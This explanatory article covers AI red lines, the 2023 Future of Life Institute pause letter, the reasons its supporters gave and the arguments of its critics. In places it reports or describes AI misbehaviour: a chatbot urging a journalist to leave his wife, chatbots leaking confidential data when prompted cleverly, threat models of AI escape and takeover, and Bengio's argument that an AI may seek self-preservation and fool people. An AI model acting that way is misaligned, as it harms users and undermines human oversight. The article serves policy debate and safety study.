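# Red lines for AI: the 2023 pause debate and the case for fixed limits

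## What is a red line for AI, and how does it differ from a pause?

A red line for artificial intelligence (AI) is a prohibition on some use or behaviour that holds under all circumstances, however much anyone might gain by crossing it. A pause halts some AI work for a set time or until certain conditions are met. The two are easy to confuse because campaigners and politicians often ask for both at once.

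Two cases show the difference between a red line and a pause. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI safety, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. Several thousand people had begun to sign it in March 2023. The nuclear principle has no end date, and a more reliable model would not loosen it. It also barely restricts AI developers, who remain free to train and sell any model for other purposes. The pause would have halted the central activity of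 several companies at once, and its signatories expected the work to resume.

Neither text was binding. The readout records what two leaders affirmed and is not a treaty, and its wording is weaker than some later accounts suggest. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for an international agreement, describe a ban on handing launch authority to AI as a principle on which the United States and China have already agreed. The two presidents affirmed only a need for human control, and did not define control or set out a way to check it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still calling for human control in November 2026, when he told the Security Council that the decision to use nuclear weapons must rest with human beings alone for as long as the weapons exist, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

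### Uses and behaviours

The Global Call's organisers define red lines as "specific prohibitions on AI uses or behaviors" too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. A post on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, calls them "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions". Under case-by-case governance, a regulator weighs a product's risks against its benefits, attaches conditions, and may well approve it. A red line rules out approval in advance. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, traces the idea to international humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints. Its precedents are the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, whose drafters chose to prohibit certain risks instead of managing them.

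A red line can still have exceptions in its definition. One of the Global Call's examples covers systems able to copy or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization", so authorized copying falls outside it. Unlike in ordinary regulation, the drafters settle the exceptions beforehand, so nobody can argue when a case arises that crossing the line would be worth it.

Use red lines limit what people may do with AI, while behavioural red lines limit what an AI system itself may do, even in the service of a user's request. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight co-authors, illustrates both with surveillance. The European Union's AI Act sets a use red line by restricting how people may use AI-based video surveillance. A behavioural red line would prohibit an AI agent (a program that takes actions on someone's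 behalf) from spying through webcams, even where spying would help it with a legitimate task. A city can therefore break a use red line by installing forbidden cameras whose software works exactly as designed, whereas an agent can break a behavioural red line while carrying out an innocent request.

Some harms, such as impersonation, need both kinds of red line. The OECD post includes a ban on directing an AI system to mimic a real person and a requirement that the system never claim to be human. The ban covers a fraudster who uses AI to pose as someone else, while the requirement covers a chatbot that tells a user it is a real person, whether or not anyone intended it to.

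The distinction matters most for enforcement. Russell and his co-authors expect governments to enforce use red lines mainly *ex post*, through penalties after a violation. Most law on human conduct is enforced this way, and it works because people know the rules and want to avoid the penalties. Penalties cannot deter software in the same way, though they can still deter the company that built it. For behavioural red lines, Russell and his co-authors would therefore add *ex ante* measures, which apply before deployment: design requirements, registration, licensing and certification. The balance between the two approaches would depend on how severe the harm is and how feasible it is to prevent.

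Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A system that misbehaves but can still be switched off has not reached that point. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* argues for *ex ante* rules here because liability, fines and even criminal penalties cannot deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of human control. There might also be nobody left who could enforce the penalties. The post compares this to nuclear power, where operators must prove an extraordinarily low probability of failure before they start a reactor, whether or not they yet know how to design one that safe.

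A safety case is the document that sets out such a proof. Russell and his co-authors use the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. It applies only to that application and environment, so a safety case for a model that answers questions about tax forms would not cover the same model with access to a bank's network.

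Existing rules fit this pattern fairly well. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that governments that prohibit anything about general-purpose AI mostly prohibit certain uses. About half of those use-based prohibitions are in binding law, and about half name some mechanism for detecting violations, though it may not be in operation. The international debate on red lines has instead moved to dangerous capabilities, which developers would have to show a model lacks before releasing it.

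Writers often mix a third word, "capability", with the other two. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) groups unacceptable "applications, capabilities and behaviors" together. A model that can write malicious code has that capability even if it never engages in the behaviour of writing any. Yet the Global Call's list of behavioural red lines includes a ban on developing systems "capable of" replicating themselves without authorization, which would rule out a system with that ability even if it never used it. Developers would have to do far more to comply with a ban on a capability than with a ban on the corresponding behaviour, so readers of any proposal have to check which one it bans.

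### Prohibitions, thresholds and pauses

Most proposals to restrain AI development concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), from Washington State's public-affairs broadcaster TVW, describes them as "increasingly powerful general purpose systems". The models that qualify change over time. GPT-4 was a frontier model when the 2023 letter appeared but is not one now.

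Developers' own rules for these models are mostly capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading AI companies pledged to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", as quoted by the Global Call's organisers. A developer that reaches the threshold can continue if its safeguards are adequate, so the pledge is not a red line, though people regularly call it one. A threshold can still require a halt, as in OpenAI's rule for models with a critical level of ability in cyberattack, which is to "halt further development" until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

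Some research also uses the term loosely. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, describes red lines as proposals to trigger large responses from developers or governments at a particular threshold. This definition describes a capability threshold. The interviewed researchers disagreed about whether such lines would be effective for AI that does research autonomously, and one former employee of a frontier laboratory called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Their answers are evidence about capability thresholds but show little about support for outright bans, since someone could favour bans while distrusting thresholds, or the reverse.

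The 2023 letter called for a temporary pause of at least six months on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4". If the laboratories did not act quickly, its signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. It is hard to measure how powerful a model is before it exists, so the usual substitute is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. Developers can estimate compute in advance, and it roughly tracks capability, though better training methods produce more capable models with the same amount. The signatories set no compute threshold, but they quoted OpenAI's suggestion that the most advanced efforts might one day agree to limit the growth of compute, and they asked for oversight of large pools of computing power.

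A pause can also last until certain conditions are met instead of ending on a set date. The best-known example is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. Supporters disagree about what to call this. A signatory writing in Asia Times said it was "not a call for a temporary pause, as we saw in 2023" and described it as a global ban, while the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported it under a heading about a "Superintelligence Moratorium". The prohibition could become permanent if scientists never reach consensus, but it is structured as a conditional pause because the statement names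 what would lift it. By contrast, a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

| Kind of limit | Example | What stops | For how long | What lifts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional prohibition (red line) | No AI control over nuclear launch | One use or behaviour; other AI work goes on | Permanently | Nothing |
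| Capability threshold | OpenAI's rule on critical cyberattack ability | Further development of a model past the stated level | As long as safeguards fall short | Adequate safeguards |
| Time-limited pause | The 2023 letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The end of the period |
| Conditional pause | *Statement on Superintelligence* | Development of superintelligence | No fixed term | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public buy-in |

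Actual proposals often combine several rows. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay in which he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In the same essay he backed a threshold that would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. He also announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he also urged Congress to require a recurring pause, in which developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train successors. Rejecting a general pause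 can be consistent with supporting limited ones, and the 2023 signatories also wrote that they were not asking for a pause on AI development in general.

### From the Asilomar principles to 2026

The modern series of public calls began in January 2017, when the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar in California, the site of a famous 1975 meeting on the hazards of recombinant DNA. The conference produced the institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a set of 23 statements grouped under research issues, ethics and values, and longer-term issues. The principles have since received 5,720 signatures.

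Hardly anything in the Asilomar AI Principles is a red line. Under principle 18, states should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, but the weapons are not banned. Principle 21 is that planning and mitigation should be in proportion to a risk's expected impact, which fairly summarizes case-by-case governance. Under principle 22, systems designed to improve or replicate themselves in ways that could lead to rapid growth "must be subject to strict safety and control measures", and principle 23 would allow superintelligence if it serves widely shared ethical ideals and benefits all of humanity. By 2025, prominent campaigns wanted to prohibit unauthorized self-replication, and to prohibit superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and strong public support for it. The 2023 letter falls between the principles and these prohibitions, since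 its signatories quoted principle 20, that advanced AI needs planning "with commensurate care and resources", and complained that nobody was doing this planning.

The Global Call's organisers count the texts of 2018, 2021 and 2024 below among the precedents for their campaign.

- January 2017: participants at Asilomar draw up their principles for beneficial AI.
- 2018: supporters of the Universal Guidelines for AI call for an obligation to shut down any system that people can no longer control.
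- 2021: all 193 member states of UNESCO adopt a recommendation against AI for social scoring and mass surveillance.
- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter.
- 2023: signatories of a Center for AI Safety letter acknowledge a risk of human extinction from AI.
- 2024: scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing call for red lines, including one on autonomous replication.
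- 2024: AI companies in Seoul pledge to set thresholds for intolerable risk.
- November 2024: Biden and Xi affirm human control over the use of nuclear weapons.
- September 2025: the Global Call's signatories ask governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026.
- October 2025: the *Statement on Superintelligence* appears.
- March 2026: a coalition demands, in the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration, that AI serve humanity and not the reverse.
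- July 2026: staff at the biggest AI companies urge the US government to slow the pace of development, according to ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).
- September 2026: Amodei calls on AI firms to slow down, as reported in Daily Sabah's *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026).
- 23 November 2026: Guterres asks states for a multilateral framework on AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).
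- 30 November 2026: Amodei asks for a US government power to halt development temporarily, hours before OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on superintelligence, as The Business Times reported.

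## What did the 2023 pause letter ask for, and on what grounds?

The pause letter came out of a few months of rapid change in the AI industry. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January 2023 more than 100 million people were using it, according to Shani Murray of the University of California, Irvine. In February a Microsoft chatbot told a journalist to leave his wife. In March OpenAI released GPT-4. By then OpenAI and Microsoft had put language models into search engines and office software. These two companies were the letter's main target, according to The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio*, although the Future of Life Institute addressed it to every AI laboratory.

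OpenAI itself had written, in a statement on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can, that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems. The signatories quoted this and replied: "We agree. That point is now." The reply was effective because it left OpenAI disputing only the date. But OpenAI had conceded less than the exchange suggests, because a developer can pass a review and carry on, whereas the signatories wanted training to stop first.

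### Publication and signatures

The letter is dated 22 March 2023 and became public about 28 March. Someone had shared the embargoed text on social media, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Kahn (2023) reported the first count of signatories on the morning of 29 March, in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*.

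The most precise later signature count is 27,565, from a Future of Life Institute PDF created on 5 May 2023. The institute's other totals do not rise steadily. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, put the number above 30,000 on 31 March, but the institute's mid-April policy paper put it above 20,000. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) put it above 30,000 by September. False signatures probably explain the dip, since people maliciously added names in the first days and the institute then tightened its checks.

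The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Stuart Russell, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. They included the economist Daron Acemoglu; Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018; and Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI was building its own large models. Three researchers at Google's sister company DeepMind also signed, but nobody from OpenAI had signed when The Decoder first reported on the letter. A signature is evidence of support for the pause, but not of agreement with every argument in the letter. The institute admitted that some signatories had hedged.

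### The terms of the pause

The signatories asked "all AI labs" to stop training systems beyond GPT-4, though very few labs could train one. The request did not cover selling or using such systems. Supporters did not always make this distinction. In a 2023 interview with the World Economic Forum, Russell described the request as a pause on "development and release", which would have been broader.

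Kahn noticed at once that the letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". In its FAQ, the institute suggested measuring power by training compute and pausing only training runs above some threshold, but it did not name one. GPT-4 would have been an awkward reference point because OpenAI had not published how much compute was used to train it. The institute relied on an estimate by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch that GPT-4 took about 700% more compute than the next-largest model, Google's Minerva. If that was right, the pause would have stopped OpenAI first, while its rivals could have kept training bigger models until they matched GPT-4's compute.

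The pause was to start immediately and last at least six months. It is less clear whether it would then end, because the letter set no maximum. In its April policy paper, the institute described the request as a pause "until" laboratories had protocols to ensure that their systems were safe, which would make it conditional. The wording of the request favours a time limit, but elsewhere in the letter the signatories wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once there was good reason for confidence in the results. In September 2023, a company that had agreed to the pause could have argued that it had done its part, and the institute could have disagreed.

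The signatories also wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, but they proposed no method of verification. If the laboratories did not act quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium, but they set no deadline and did not say which governments should act or under what law.

The letter asked laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Criminal courts use this standard of proof, and the signatories did not explain what evidence would meet it for an AI model. In a footnote they claimed ample legal precedent, but their one example comes from the OECD's AI Principles, under which systems must not pose "unreasonable safety risk". This is a much weaker test, since it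 tolerates reasonable risks, and the principles are not binding law. Another passage says developers need more confidence in a system the larger its potential effects. An official who judges systems one at a time could work with this sliding scale, but proof beyond a reasonable doubt is closer to the spirit of a red line.

The signatories did not ask for a halt to AI development in general. People could keep using all the systems already on the market, including GPT-4, and the signatories urged developers to make those systems more accurate, transparent and robust. Russell complained that some people had misread the letter as a ban on AI research. The signatories pointed to earlier restraint over technologies such as human cloning. In its FAQ, the institute added the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists prohibited some recombinant DNA experiments and wrote safety rules for others.

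### *Policymaking in the Pause*

Besides the pause, the signatories wanted governments to build up their capacity to regulate AI. They asked for new regulators, tracking of powerful systems and large pools of computing power, ways to identify synthetic content and leaked models, auditing, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), published on 12 April and revised a week later, develops most of these requests in seven recommendations. It leaves out the institutions for coping with disruption, arguably the hardest item on the letter's list.

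| Subject | What the institute wanted governments to do |
|---|---|
| Auditing | Require accredited outside auditors to certify general-purpose and other high-risk systems before deployment |
| Computing power | Make access to large amounts of it conditional on a risk assessment |
| National agencies | Create regulators able to set thresholds, demand impact assessments and enforce rules |
| Liability | Hold developers of general-purpose systems strictly liable, meaning liable even if they were not negligent |
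| Leaks | Require watermarks in models, so that developers can identify stolen copies |
| Safety research | Increase public funding, and reserve at least 25% of the resources of any national AI laboratory for safety |
| AI-generated content | Fund ways to trace where content came from, and require chatbots to disclose that they are not human |

The recommendation on computing power comes closest to explaining how a pause could be verified. Training a model like GPT-4 took thousands of specialized chips running for months, and the chip supply chain is highly centralized, so governments can monitor computing power more easily than talent, data or algorithms. The institute wanted them to monitor its use in data centres and require cloud providers to check who their customers are. It also proposed chip firmware that would alert regulators to unauthorized training runs. In April 2023 hardly any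 of this existed. American export rules from 2022 required licences only for shipments to certain countries, so they could not reveal a large training run inside the United States. Some Chinese companies had also got around the rules by renting computing power from cloud providers. A pause that began that spring would therefore have depended largely on trusting the companies to comply.

The institute wanted audits similar to the "conformity assessments" in the European Union's draft AI Act. It contrasted these with the voluntary American framework, which let organizations "accept" the risks they created for everyone else. Its test for certification was one a regulator could apply, but it was milder than the letter's standard for the protocols, which was safety beyond a reasonable doubt. A developer would have to show that it had taken appropriate measures against the risks and disclose any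 remaining risks "deemed tolerable".

The case for spending more on safety was that private investors had put nearly $100 billion into AI in 2022, while by one estimate only about 100 people in the world worked full time on making AI safe. The institute acknowledged that the estimate was disputed and defended it as a lower bound.

None of the seven recommendations would have imposed a moratorium, although the letter had made that the fallback. The Future of Life Institute presented them as steps governments could take whether or not the laboratories stopped. It conceded that governments might not complete them all within six months, but argued that a pause would at least "hold the moving target still" while they began. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, later discussed the proposals at a US Senate forum, according to its *Developing possible AI rules for the US*. By September 2023 the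 institute was emphasising three of them most: registration of large concentrations of computing power, audits, and licences that developers could obtain only by proving their systems safe. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, complained that the "steering wheel and brakes" for AI did not yet exist.

### Why the leading supporters signed

In the letter, the signatories asked whether machines should flood people with propaganda, take over even fulfilling jobs, and perhaps one day outnumber and replace humanity. They also argued that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide such things. The letter's most prominent supporters gave more definite reasons, which are not always consistent with each other.

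Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, compared superintelligence to an asteroid on course for Earth. He took the core of his argument from the mathematician I. J. Good. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outdoes people at all such tasks could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Without people in the process, each round might take weeks or hours instead of the years human researchers need. The resulting system could kill everyone without being malicious. People drove the West African black rhino to extinction because they had other uses for its habitat and horns, and a superintelligence with goals unlike ours could do the same to us. He argued that researchers had no trustworthy plan to prevent this and needed time.

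Tegmark believed the heads of the AI companies had good intentions, and noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had both voiced concern in public. Neither had agreed to the pause, which he attributed to commercial and geopolitical pressure. "No player can pause alone," he wrote. The letter therefore called for a pause by all the key actors, with governments stepping in if they did not agree to one. In its FAQ, the institute guessed that the laboratories would like to pause if their competitors did too. To people who feared that China would pull ahead, Tegmark answered that six months would not change the outcome, and that the contest was a "suicide race" that no country could win.

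Tegmark overstated the results of a 2022 survey when he wrote that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. In its April paper, the institute reported the survey more carefully, writing that nearly half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, which includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

Russell relied less on forecasts. His main complaint was that developers do not understand how their systems work and so cannot guarantee what they will do. He made his case for the letter in The Guardian on 2 April 2023, arguing that governments must step in if technology companies refuse to see the risks, according to *AI has much to offer humanity. It could also wreak terrible harm* (2023) from CHAI, the research centre he founded at Berkeley.

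Russell explained the problem to the World Economic Forum. A language model is an enormous circuit with perhaps a trillion parameters, which are adjusted in training until it predicts the next word well. It learns from text written by people with goals, such as winning an election or persuading someone to marry them, so a system that imitates them well may pick up similar goals. Russell gave the Microsoft chatbot as a possible example, because it kept returning to its declarations of love after the journalist tried to change the subject to baseball and rakes. He allowed that there could be other explanations, and this part of his case was conjecture. His firmer point was that nobody could check what the systems had learned. He told CNN (2023), "We don't know if they reason", or whether they have learned goals of their own.

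At the time, developers controlled their models mainly by having thousands of people rate the answers and training the models on the ratings. Russell compared this to saying "bad dog" and hoping. When OpenAI announced that its new model misbehaved 29% less often than the previous generation, he took this mainly as evidence that the model still misbehaved. He thought that a company unable to make its system obey the rules should not release it, just as the operator of a nuclear plant could not excuse an explosion by saying that explosions are hard to prevent. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, told senators that December that developers should have to demonstrate safety to regulators before release, as makers of aircraft and medicines do, and he named a few behaviours they should have to rule out.

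Russell's objection would have stood even without a race, because a laboratory with no competitors would understand its models no better. He was also calmer than Tegmark about existing systems. He had little fear that GPT-4 would go rogue, and worried more that someone would use it to write a million pieces of disinformation, each tailored to one reader, "before lunch". But he thought companies should not build AGI until they knew how to keep control of it. Six months seems too short to meet that condition, and Russell described the pause only as a way for regulation to catch up.

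Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, wrote that he probably would not have signed the letter a year earlier. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he said he changed his mind because AI had accelerated unexpectedly. Machines could now pass for human in conversation, he wrote, and ChatGPT had made competition so intense that companies might abandon their habits of openness and caution. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he told the US Senate in July that he and his fellow laureates, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, had all revised their estimates of when AI would reach human levels of broad competence.

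Bengio stressed dangers that came from people. He wrote that people with bad intentions could use GPT-4 and its successors to manipulate voters, though it would be "technically wrong" to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous. Powerful AI could also concentrate power in a few individuals, companies or countries. He and Tegmark disagreed about how much the distant future should count. Tegmark thought every other risk stops mattering if superintelligence causes extinction within decades. Bengio distanced himself from "long-termism" and wanted to weigh each risk by its size and probability, which gives considerable weight to the more tangible harms people suffer today. He had only slim hope that the companies would comply, but he signed to start a public debate. He suspected that many people inside the companies would welcome rules that also bound their less cautious competitors.

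Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University and a critic of language models, had almost the opposite worry from Tegmark, who feared machines that would be too competent. Marcus objected that companies were releasing unreliable ones to the whole world, in what he called "a perfect storm of corporate irresponsibility, widespread adoption, lack of regulation" and unknowns. A reader who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could therefore have signed for his reasons. But those reasons fit the letter's central request less well, because the pause would have left the models producing made-up facts in 2023 on the market. It could have helped only indirectly, by keeping larger versions off the market and by turning researchers towards reliability, as the signatories had asked.

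Six months later Marcus was, if anything, more concerned. In the Future of Life Institute's September release, he wrote that there had been plenty of talk and photo opportunities but no new laws, that no major company had committed to transparency about its training data, and that nobody had found a way to stop language models "making stuff up". In the same release, Bengio praised governments for their openness to dialogue.

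## Was the letter worried about the wrong danger?

Some of the letter's harshest critics wanted stricter rules for AI companies, and thought the signatories had overlooked harm those companies were already doing. Others thought the companies were doing mostly good, and that the signatories were afraid of machines nobody yet knew how to build. Both camps accused the signatories of hype, which makes them easy to confuse, but they wanted quite different things from governments, and some of their arguments contradict each other.

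Two of the critics are named Mitchell. Margaret Mitchell, who works on AI ethics, co-wrote the best-known statement about present harms. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute who studies AI and complex systems, argued that fears of extinction had no scientific basis.

### Harm from systems already in use

The research the signatories cited included a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". The nickname refers to how such models string words together without understanding them. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, replied to the letter on 31 March 2023, three days after it became public. They published their reply through DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded.

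The letter's critics argued that AI does harm because people and companies choose to deploy it. They said companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale to build products that enriched a few, while synthetic media spread fast and reproduced old forms of oppression, and power became concentrated in a few hands. They thought talk of "powerful digital minds" made all this worse, because users who imagine a mind behind the text trust it too readily, and blaming the machine excuses its maker. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. They traced the signatories' priorities to longtermism, a school of thought that gives great weight to the far future, and called it a dangerous ideology.

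They wanted laws ensuring that people could always tell when they were looking at synthetic media. Companies would have to disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for their products' output. They agreed with the signatories that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide these matters, but they did not want academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money to do so either. They wanted the people AI affects most to have a say, such as immigrants at "digital border walls", artists whose work companies had taken, and workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering a model's output.

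Gebru and her co-authors also questioned the assumption behind any pause that society can choose only how fast AI develops. Companies chose to build ever larger models because they expected to profit, and regulation could push them to build something else. After a six-month pause, a laboratory could resume the same project.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more practical case in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They accepted that misinformation, jobs and safety were three of the main risks of AI, but argued that the signatories had focused on a speculative version of each risk rather than the one already hurting people.

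The signatories had warned of AI-generated propaganda. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that disinformation is easy to write but hard to distribute, and that free models capable of writing it had been available for a while without any prominent campaign using them. They worried more about ordinary users who trust a chatbot to get facts right. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them.

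On jobs, they thought the signatories had taken OpenAI's word for GPT-4's abilities. A model's score on the bar exam is weak evidence of how useful it is in a law office. They expected AI to shift power from workers to companies, as when developers trained image generators on artists' work without paying for it, or when workers who filtered toxic text for ChatGPT earned less than $2 an hour. As for loss of control, chatbots already leaked confidential details to anyone who phrased a request cleverly. An assistant with access to someone's accounts could be an easy target for hackers even if models became no more capable.

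Narayanan and Kapoor thought containment suited nuclear weapons better than software that was cheap to build and getting cheaper. They favoured product safety and consumer protection law instead, with different rules for a search engine, a personal assistant and a medical tool. They also suggested taxing AI companies to fund the arts. They have since developed their position into a general view of AI as a "normal" technology like electricity, as the Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarized it.

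They were less dismissive of the distant future than Gebru and her co-authors, who called the digital minds "imaginary". According to Techdirt, Narayanan tweeted that the signatories' questions about loss of control were "valid long-term concerns", but that people had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present harms.

A pause on training would have done nothing about models already on sale. But Gebru and her co-authors went too far in claiming that the letter addressed "none of the ongoing harms". The letter asked for provenance and watermarking systems to help people tell real media from synthetic, and they agreed with that request, having proposed such systems in their 2021 paper. The Future of Life Institute's April policy paper moved further towards their position on liability and disclosure. Their complaint still holds for the pay of content filterers and the use of artists'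 work, because none of the paper's recommendations dealt with either.

The charge of distraction is harder to assess. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that "sci-fi worries" had taken attention and resources from more pressing risks, but they gave no figures. The institute estimated that about 100 people were working full time on AI safety, which suggests there were few resources to divert. Marcus and Bengio, who both signed the letter, had also given plenty of weight to present harms.

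The charge of distraction also depends on how likely the larger danger is. If AI has a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe for the whole species, nobody could reasonably call that risk a distraction from underpaid work, however bad the pay. If the chance is one in a billion, almost any attention to it is too much. Critics who made the charge were therefore assuming that the danger was unlikely, but mostly other people argued for that assumption.

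### The case that the danger is remote

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, made that case on 7 April 2023 in a public conversation titled *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea*.

LeCun was sure that machines would surpass people in every domain, probably within a few decades, but he denied that they were close. He argued in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)* that people mistake fluency for intelligence, and that a language model understands the world only superficially because it has learned almost entirely from text. It trains on roughly a trillion words, which would take a person about 22,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, yet no company had built a car that could drive itself everywhere. He concluded that it was too early to work out how to make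 human-level AI safe, comparing the task to designing seat belts for a car that does not exist.

He also thought people project their own nature onto machines. Humans want to dominate because they belong to a social species, and solitary animals have no such drive. Engineers would choose an AI system's objectives and could make it submissive. He found it very unlikely that people clever enough to build a superintelligence would be unable to give it good objectives.

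Ng focused on the danger that AI could escape. The institute had compared its pause to the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, but Ng thought this was a poor comparison because biologists then were working with viruses that really could have got out and spread. For AI to escape, someone would first have to build AGI, which would then have to outwit billions of people who did not want it to harm them. He called this implausible "for decades or maybe centuries". Governments could also order companies to shut down their servers, whereas they cannot recall a virus. Ng admitted that he had expected too much of AI in the past, when he was too optimistic about self-driving cars.

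Ng and LeCun both thought a pause would do harm by delaying tools for education and healthcare. Ng also doubted that anyone could carry it out. LeCun compared a pause to the Ottoman Empire's resistance to the printing press, which he blamed for the empire's scientific decline.

LeCun and Ng wanted governments to regulate products and leave research alone. LeCun classed GPT-4 as a product, so even this position allowed governments to regulate it. He accepted that they should step in when products endanger the public, as they do with drugs and aircraft. Ng supported more safety research, transparency and auditing, all of which the signatories also wanted. Like the critics who focused on present harms, LeCun disliked OpenAI's secrecy about its models and thought that a handful of companies gaining so much influence raised a real political question.

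An audience member asked what would make a pause a good idea. LeCun answered that if a small trial revealed real harm, the developer should stop deploying that product and fix it, as carmakers did when they added better brakes and seat belts. This is sensible for harms that start small and leave time for repairs, but it does not answer Tegmark's worry about loss of control, which would not allow a second attempt.

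Ng's confidence in shutting down servers is also hard to reconcile with an argument from the other camp. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that a 4 GB model in the same class as GPT-3 already ran on a 2020 MacBook Air. A government that can close a data centre still cannot recall copies from thousands of laptops. In 2023 those copies were much weaker than GPT-4, so the example showed that Ng's safeguard would weaken as small models improved, not that dangerous AI was already beyond the authorities' reach.

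### The Munk Debate

The two sides debated in Toronto on 22 June 2023. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the resolution as "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Tegmark and Bengio argued for it, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. The Hub interviewed all four about their main arguments shortly before the debate.

Tegmark described three ways in which AI could wipe people out. A system might relentlessly pursue a goal that conflicts with ours. Someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible might get hold of an obedient superintelligence. The third was competition, which he thought people discussed least. Companies that kept human managers would lose to companies run by AI, and the same would happen to armies and governments, until people were no longer in control or needed. To those who thought human-level AI was far off,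 he replied that only three years earlier most AI researchers had expected machines to take decades to master language.

Bengio's main argument was that once many people could use AI smarter than us, it was "almost certain" that somebody would give it instructions leading to a catastrophe, through malice or misunderstanding. He did not know when that would be, but even 20 years would worry him, because the world had spent decades doing little about climate change.

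Bengio also answered LeCun's point about the drive to dominate. He argued that a machine could seek control without such a drive, and without anyone programming it to. It has to keep running to achieve almost any goal, so self-preservation becomes a useful subgoal, and to preserve itself it may try to control its surroundings, including by pleasing or fooling the people around it. Because people find it very hard to specify exactly what they want, Bengio expected some mismatch between their intentions and the goal the machine pursued.

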